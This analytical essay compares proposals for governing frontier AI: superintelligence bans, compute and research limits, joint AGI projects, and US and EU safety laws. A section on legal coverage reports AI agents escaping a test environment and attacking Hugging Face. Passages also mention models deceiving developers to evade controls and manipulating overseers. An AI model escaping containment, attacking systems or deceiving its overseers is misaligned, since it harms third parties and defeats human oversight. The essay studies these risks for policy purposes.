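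The campaign group ControlAI argues for a treaty banning superintelligence. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) in the online magazine Persuasion in June. His central argument is that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in TIME that September, he urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

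The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency like the IAEA. PauseAI (2024) proposed that developers should train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if someone could guarantee their safety. If nobody ever can, the pause would be permanent. The proposed compute limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's. Even a developer who could prove a system safe would need "strong democratic control" before building it.

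*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The paper also finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most other countries.

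### Defining the forbidden system

A law against superintelligence has to define it. Article II of the agreement defines it as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes what people fear clearly enough, but it is useless as a legal test because only the destruction of humanity would conclusively show that an AI met the definition.

Scher and colleagues get around this by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. A prosecutor would then have to prove only how much compute they used. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. PauseAI's proposal has this problem because it also covers models that developers expect to be more capable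 than GPT-4, so a developer could avoid the rule by claiming to expect a less capable model.

Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. The agreement needs exceptions because a large model that predicts the weather might exceed the limit without threatening anyone. A small model might be dangerous if someone found a better way to train it, or let it work on each problem for much longer. A superintelligence built by some method other than today's machine learning might need far less compute than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have to change in that case, and that enforcement might become much harder.

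They also admit that their definition of AI, adapted from an American whistleblower protection bill, may be too broad and should not cover things like spellcheckers. Careful drafting could address this, but forbidden research is harder to define.

### Restricting research

Most scientists would find Article VIII the hardest to accept. It restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would decide which research may continue under supervision and which is prohibited. States could not allow prohibited research to be funded, taught or published.

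Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary. If states limited only compute, developers could get the same results by improving their algorithms. By one estimate, the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. The next invention like it could come with little warning.

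Proponents point to precedents in American law. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons design has counted as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI research is also a larger and more public field than nuclear weapons design, which was small and mostly belonged to governments from the start. AI has textbooks and university courses, and much of what the agreement would restrict grows out of ordinary computer science.

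Nobody has yet defined which research the treaty would prohibit. Scher (2026) deliberately leaves the question open in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up on enforcement. That is understandable in a paper about verification, but Scher thinks penalties could include prison, and a state cannot sensibly agree to imprison people for an undefined category of research. He also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

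Small experiments are another difficulty. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number anyone could own without registering. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

Scher replies that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually have to test them on a big cluster, where inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, and most would obey the law. He guesses informally that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

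Tracking scientists seems reasonable while people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs chips but hardly any scientists, so tracking them achieves little. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this. Companies have worked hard since then to automate AI research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. The agreement lets people keep running existing models, which becomes more dangerous the later it takes effect.

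### How long a compute limit would last

Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, a hundred times the limit. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, someone could train that model within the limit after a little over four years. If it fell sixtyfold each year, they could do so in less than 14 months.

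The research ban is supposed to slow this down. If research effort fell to 10%, as Scher guesses, and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would last ten times as long, or roughly 11 to 42 years. Both assumptions may be too hopeful, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and AI systems might do some of the work. Still, a halt of decades clearly depends on the research ban, because without it the limit on compute would last a few years at most.

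If algorithms improved anyway, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under monitoring, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that even if states could verify a moratorium, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A halt of this kind gives researchers time to solve the alignment problem, but it fails if they haven't solved it by the time the limits can no longer be enforced.

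### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, but leave the details to governments:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious joint development project is running under global monitoring.

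The track record would be hard to interpret, because researchers could work only with systems well below superintelligence during the halt, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect the toughest problems to appear only in much more capable ones. Ten years of success with weak models might therefore be little evidence about strong ones. Unless someone developed a theory good enough to predict how a superintelligence would behave before building it, governments would have to take a risk at the end of the halt that they had refused to take at the beginning.

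Finke finds problems with other conditions for lifting the restrictions. A panel of experts might weigh the dangers differently from the governments that appointed it. If governments judged misuse controls by the number of AI accidents and crimes, someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could deliberately cause some. And if the joint project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

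None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke's own proposal is weaker than a halt, because it would limit training compute for five years while AI kept improving through better data and algorithms. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. States could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far.

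The two plans also differ in what happens if governments disagree. Finke's compute limit would lapse unless they agreed to extend it, while MIRI's halt would continue until both the United States and China wanted to relax it. Anyone who accepts MIRI's first premise should prefer MIRI's rule, because five years may well be too short to solve alignment. Governments would sign Finke's plan more readily, though, because they are more willing to accept a restriction when they can see how it could end.

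## The case for a joint AGI project run by democracies

Some people want several governments to build AGI together from the start and share control of it. They argue that if governments only regulate AGI, whichever company or country builds it first will still own it and hold most of the power it brings. MIRI's researchers would allow a joint development project only towards the end of the halt they propose.

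The most detailed proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. He defines an international project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and he concentrates on coalitions of democracies that include the United States. His definition of AGI is stricter than many: AI that could do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, more cheaply than a human at any level of expertise. He expects the project to go on to develop superintelligence.

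Whether such a project is a good idea depends on what would happen without it. MacAskill compares it with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Where a joint project might do better | Where it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; likelier to share benefits formally; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, so it could fall behind or make bad decisions; more people to keep secrets from leaking |
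| Private companies under regulation | Likelier to be a monopoly, so less racing; more government help with security | Concentrates power; less innovation |
| A project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of stalemate in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

The main argument against a purely American project is that it could lead to dictatorship. Governments normally depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AGI could do their work, a leader who controlled it would need far fewer of them. Allies with a real say over the system could object while their objections could still have an effect.

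The argument against having private companies build AGI is that they race each other. A project with no close rival could stop for a few months if its researchers found a problem, and MacAskill thinks even a pause that short could be hugely valuable once AI systems are speeding up AI research. But the project can pause only because it has a monopoly, so anyone who fears concentrated power more than a race should prefer several well-regulated companies. MacAskill prefers a project run by a group of democracies to one run by the UN, partly because he thinks it is more likely to happen.

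MacAskill tentatively calls a joint project the "most desirable feasible proposal" for managing the move to superintelligence. He is least sure that it is better than well-regulated private development. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone would speed up AI progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. He is more confident that somebody should have a good design ready in case political opinion suddenly changes.

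Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more favourable to a joint project. He ranks a private project, a national one and a US-led allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate. The high ranking for legitimacy seems generous, because he expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult its allies.

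### How the project would work

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but he leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. Other governments could buy shares, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but the companies would get no votes. He admits that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. The United States would still own 52% and could decide most matters alone, but it would need its allies' consent for major ones.

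The governments would pay one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, which the project would own. Major decisions would include which developer to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what limits to place on the values that developers train into it. One limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

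The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which seems at odds with the plan's safety aims. He accepts this because he wants the project to have a big lead when AI systems can do safety research themselves. An extra month then would be more useful than an extra month now because many more researchers would be at work. MIRI's objection that people would first have to trust those AI systems applies here too. MacAskill thinks people could control systems of roughly human ability, or pay them.

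Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. A developer could exceed it with the project's permission, under oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities while encouraging helpful ones, such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. Much AI research is programming, and few companies would want to sell a model that was bad at programming.

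Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably kept to the training limit and did not attack members. Together they would receive 10% of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. That share would be worth very little unless AGI came to do much of the world's work. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

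The hardest problem is stopping the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. MacAskill would put half the computing power in other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founding countries a kill switch for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the models' weights so that unlocking them required six of the nine governments.

One way to split the decryption key among governments is Shamir's secret sharing. The key becomes the constant term of an otherwise random polynomial of degree five, and each government receives one point on the curve. Any six governments can combine their points to recover the key, but five points reveal nothing about it.

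This would protect stored copies of the model, but the chips that run it need the decrypted version. Whoever hosts those chips might be able to copy that version unless the hardware prevented it. MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a softer version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the American government broke the agreement, it could then keep using the chips it owned.

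### Intelsat as a precedent

MacAskill based his design on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, covers the consortium's early history. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion was a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States led.

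The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone, and its allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. It shared control anyway, mostly for political reasons. A system that served developing countries would spread American influence and keep them away from communism, and imposing it on them would have undermined both aims. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites would mainly have served rich countries. The satellites needed ground stations abroad, which required some cooperation from other countries.

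Congress passed a law in 1962 that set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a communications satellite system. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and a guaranteed majority, although important decisions needed some allied support. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. After the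 Cold War the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, which was privatised in 2001.

With Intelsat, the United States shared control of a strategic technology that it could have kept to itself. AGI would be much harder to share because it matters more militarily. Armed forces could run their own satellites alongside Intelsat's, but a model good enough for civilian research would probably be useful for military research too. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this, but reply that the United States depends on its allies far more for AI than it did for satellites. Nobody can currently replace the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

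The promise to renegotiate is the weakest part of the comparison. In 1964 the Europeans expected the American lead to shrink, so they could wait for better terms. With AGI, the lead might grow. MacAskill's treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might need nothing from its allies, so they would be wise to insist at the start on whatever they wanted.

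### A secret laboratory and an open model

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much more cautious joint laboratory. (Miotti later founded ControlAI.) Only MAGIC could train models above a compute limit. They suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MIRI's. Cloud companies would block larger training runs elsewhere, and members would control exports of AI chips.

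MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as existing ones. They would build more capable models only if they succeeded, and otherwise wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be scientific, such as medical discoveries, which all members would share. The laboratory would have no connection to the internet, and researchers who revealed its secrets could go to prison. It might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

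Any country could join. *Taking control* (2023), another early proposal for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight", with world leaders and AI experts deciding which innovations are safe, but it does not limit membership to democracies. Secrets would be harder to keep with more members, so Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. They expect countries to join for a share of the benefits and greater safety, but do not consider whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible.

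On 22 September 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron proposed a third kind of project at the UN General Assembly. He said he did not want any country to become a vassal of a great power, and called on countries to pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model. He named European states, Canada, India, Brazil, Singapore and countries in Africa and the Gulf as possible partners, according to Haqqin.az's *Макрон бросает вызов Трампу* (2026). Not all of these are democracies. ДУМА's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026) reported that this was his last speech to the Assembly as president, so someone else would have to carry out the project.

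Macron has continued to promote related ideas. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". On 3 December, he called for more public and private investment in AI, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

The three projects have different aims. MAGIC is meant to make AI safe, however long that takes. MacAskill wants a project with a big enough lead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and with allies strong enough to restrain the United States. Macron wants independence from the United States and China. His plan would spread power most widely, but it would add another competitor to the race. Nobody could withdraw a published model if it turned out to be dangerous.

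MacAskill suggests that allies could use a plan like Macron's as a bargaining tool, threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI" (named after the European joint venture that competes with Boeing) unless the United States agreed to share control. Belfield considers a project without the United States a poor second choice for its allies, partly because East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

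### Would one project have too much power?

Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single country that had signed the agreement. Forethought argues that if AI systems began improving AI fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having decided that it should. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, this depends on how fast and how long the improvement continues and how little the project needs from outsiders, and a private company is less likely to reach that position than a government project or an international consortium. This is a good reason to prefer regulated companies.

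MacAskill replies that a coalition of democracies is safer than one country because its members would fear one another and demand checks on power, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If, for illustration, each of nine democratic leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse AGI, the chance that at least five would want to is about one in 1,100.

But this calculation gives the nine leaders equal power. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could outvote all the others on ordinary matters, so the risk on those matters would still be 10%. Protection would depend on the rules for major decisions and on whether the encryption and kill switches worked. The plan would probably still be safer than an American project with no such checks. It is much less clear whether it would be safer than several companies under effective laws.

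### China, delay and mistakes

A club of democracies might also speed up the race with China. Belfield argues that a rival that could not win the race would have three options: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate. He thinks an allied project would frighten such a rival less than a purely American one, because the involvement of several governments and companies would make it harder for a leader to plan a surprise attack in secret. The project could also show rivals edited results of its safety tests. MacAskill would offer China shares and eventual membership.

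These are good reasons to include allies in a government project, but they do not show that governments should start one. A coalition that funded much larger training runs and cut uncooperative countries out of AI trade might well seem more threatening to China than today's competition between companies. MAGIC avoids this problem by inviting China from the start. Belfield thinks a project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that rivals can work together at CERN because particle physics has little military use, whereas frontier AI matters greatly for national security. He adds that the risk of espionage and theft would be very high.

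Bureaucracy is a concern for any project run by nine governments. Forethought would limit it by giving allies a say on relatively few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States. This makes the project faster but weakens the checks that justify it. Intelsat moved quickly, but COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the members signed the interim agreements. Belfield prefers to compare an allied AI project with the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies share the costs. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

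Belfield would start with a pilot. The governments would order the next generation of chips, train one frontier model with private partners and expand only if that went well. They would absorb the remaining private and national projects later. This seems a sensible way to test whether governments can run such a project, although developers would continue to race in the meantime.

A central laboratory would also be a single point of failure, because a thief could steal the world's best model from one place and no rivals could challenge a mistaken approach to alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Several companies would still be vulnerable to theft, since a thief can choose the one with the worst security. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company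 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs. Governments could require stricter vetting and windowless, sealed offices, but these would slow the work and deter many researchers.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards for a project run by the US government. Most would suit a joint project too:

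- Staff would report dangerous abilities through urgent channels. One precedent is an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
- The project would define risks that require a pause, and let technical staff call one.
- A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new training runs and some internal uses of models.
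- Auditors would examine the safety work, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model.
- A research programme would develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board would limit how far AI systems could take over the project's own research.

The pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could order a training run stopped at once. One designated person would carry out the order, and would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. At each new stage, such as using a model inside the project, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue.

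Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. During those pauses, rivals would catch up with governments that had spent a trillion dollars to get ahead. She would also give the US president the power to stop training immediately. The founders of a joint project would have to decide whether each of their leaders got the same power, and whether one leader could keep training stopped when another wanted to resume. Her safeguards are designed to prevent accidents and misuse, and she leaves the wider danger of concentrated power to others.

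## The case for binding developers by national law first

Governments would have to agree before an inspecting agency, a halt or a joint project could control any developer. Supporters of national law want to start with a power that governments already have. A legislature can order a company that works or sells in its territory to run a test or hand over a document, and a court can punish the company if it refuses. No international body can do this to an AI developer today, and even a treaty would usually need national laws to bind one. Without new national laws, developers would be constrained only by ordinary law and their own voluntary pledges while governments negotiated.

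National laws can also come quickly. California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, took less than a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its first day in force, 1 January 2026. Christoph allows five to seven years for his agency. But some legislatures are slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. (The EU is not a nation, but its regulations bind companies directly, so for this purpose they work like national law.)

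### What the existing laws require

A binding rule must specify whom it covers, what they must do, which authority can demand information from them, and what happens if they disobey. The Norway-Finland Call names no authority and no penalty, so a company can ignore it. The EU, California and New York have each adopted a law that specifies all four.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
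|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state |
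| Authority | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general investigates | A new state office receives reports and can require more; the attorney general investigates |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
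| Power to bar an unsafe model | Yes | No | No |

The AI Act is the strongest of these laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models it considers just as risky. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

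The Act states its duties in general terms, so a code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the chapter promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each model and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. They also promise to make a first report of any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

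The American laws rely mostly on disclosure. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

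The developer writes this framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The first accusation came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Enforceable commitments are an improvement on unenforceable ones, but the law sets no minimum standard for them. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

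New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is nearly identical to California's. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

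From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This rule resembles licensing, but the statement covers things like ownership and contact details, and the regulator does not judge whether the model is safe. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which a developer with annual turnover of $30 billion takes in about every second.

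### An incident the laws barely cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of coordinated agents. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

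A frontier safety law should cover this kind of event. Yet both American laws count a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise the developer has to report it only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This was a bad amendment, because near misses are what a regulator would most want to hear about.

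California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

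Developers are under some legal control even before a legislature passes an AI law, because prosecutors can use existing laws against them. But the case began after the attack, and a judge may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done beforehand.

### Why the fines don't deter

A company deciding whether to obey a safety rule can compare what it would gain by breaking the rule with what it expects to pay. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $30 billion could gain $1 billion by skipping a required test and releasing its model early, and has a 30% chance of being caught.

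- With a fine of 3% of turnover, the EU maximum, it would expect to pay 0.3 × $900 million = $270 million.
- With a fine of $1 million, the maximum in California and for a first violation in New York, it would expect to pay 0.3 × $1 million = $0.3 million.

The developer could expect to profit in both cases. The EU fine would be too small even if the developer were certain to be caught, because $900 million is less than $1 billion. To remove the incentive at a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $3.3 billion (11% of turnover). Restoring New York's original $10 million fine would make no practical difference.

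Taking the model off the market could cost the developer far more than a fine. If the model brought in all of the developer's revenue, suspending it worldwide for about six weeks would cost $3.3 billion in sales. A regulator whose territory supplied a fifth of those sales would have to suspend it for nearly seven months to cause the same loss. The suspension might need to last longer because the developer would save some running costs, but a large company would take the punishment seriously. Unlike a fine, a suspension also keeps people from using the untested model.

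The calculation leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and staff who refuse to break the law. These may well matter more to a developer than a $1 million fine, and SB 53 strengthens them by requiring publication and protecting whistleblowers. Still, a law that relies on them has little force against a developer that thinks it can beat its rivals by skipping a test.

New York legislators proposed stronger powers in a bill introduced in late October, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would let the state's AI office limit the compute developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York.

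### Proposals for a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill that goes much further. It has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

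These penalties would change how any executive weighs the risks, but the definition of superintelligence is a problem. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that the best current models already meet it. The summary doesn't specify which humans are the standard or how broad the range must be, which is vague for an offense punishable by 20 years in prison. The other definition, a system able to disempower humanity, has the same weakness as MIRI's, because nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

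The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Its sponsors therefore see national law as the first step towards an international ban. The American government would at least be more believable when it asked China to stop if it had already stopped its own developers.

The Future of Life Institute wants every country to legislate immediately. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president's response to the September meetings in New York, made four demands:

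- Licensing that forces companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is controllable and safe.
- Liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.
- A halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
- Exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

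Taken literally, the licensing demand could halt all frontier development. If MIRI is right that nobody can tell whether a superintelligence would be safe, no honest company could guarantee safety. A weaker standard, such as a safety case that independent experts find convincing, would let some development continue, but it would depend heavily on the experts' judgment.

### Licensing and liability

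Licensing, as in Christoph's plan, requires a developer to get permission before it acts, while liability lets it act without permission but makes it pay for the harm it causes. The threat of paying is supposed to make the developer careful.

An advantage of liability is that it lets the developer, which usually knows more about its model than any official does, choose the precautions and makes it pay for the harm if they fail. A Senate bill described in Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2025) would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and state and federal attorneys general sue for harm. New York's RAISE Act creates no such right for individuals, although it leaves their other legal claims intact.

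But a developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, which makes its own expected loss only $500 million, so it would save money by skipping the precaution.

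Compulsory insurance would help with harms that insurers could pay for, but insurers could not cover a $10 trillion loss. No lawsuit could follow if everyone died. Criminal liability gives executives a more personal reason to be careful, since they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but it also takes effect after the harm.

Companies may also try to avoid paying for harms even when they can afford to. In October 2026, California's attorney general joined 20 others in asking the US Supreme Court to review a decision that, they argue, lets a profitable corporation use bankruptcy to escape mass injury claims (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta to U.S. Supreme Court*, 2026). The case does not involve AI, but an AI developer facing thousands of claims could try the same strategy.

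It makes sense to use liability for harms that a developer could pay for and licensing for those it couldn't. But licensing delays useful models, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. These drawbacks are a reason to require licences only for the most capable systems.

### Can a national regulator keep up?

Legislators argue that moving its head office would do little to help a developer avoid a strict law if the law applies wherever its models are sold or used. The EU's Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, and the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A developer could avoid these laws only by giving up its customers in those places, and few would give up Europe. The Future of Life Institute's demand for market exclusion relies on the same idea.

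Market exclusion works less well against a model that a company never sells. A developer could train and use a powerful system internally in a permissive country, and the Hugging Face attack came from models in internal testing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use, but a state has little power over a laboratory with no staff, computers or customers there. American law also can't do much about a Chinese developer that doesn't need the American market. These limits are the best argument against relying on national law forever, but they don't justify leaving the developers it can reach unregulated, especially since so many of the leading ones are in California.

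Thresholds written into law also go out of date. Better algorithms would gradually let developers reach today's frontier abilities with less compute than the American threshold, and would weaken MIRI's compute limit in the same way. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature can ignore them.

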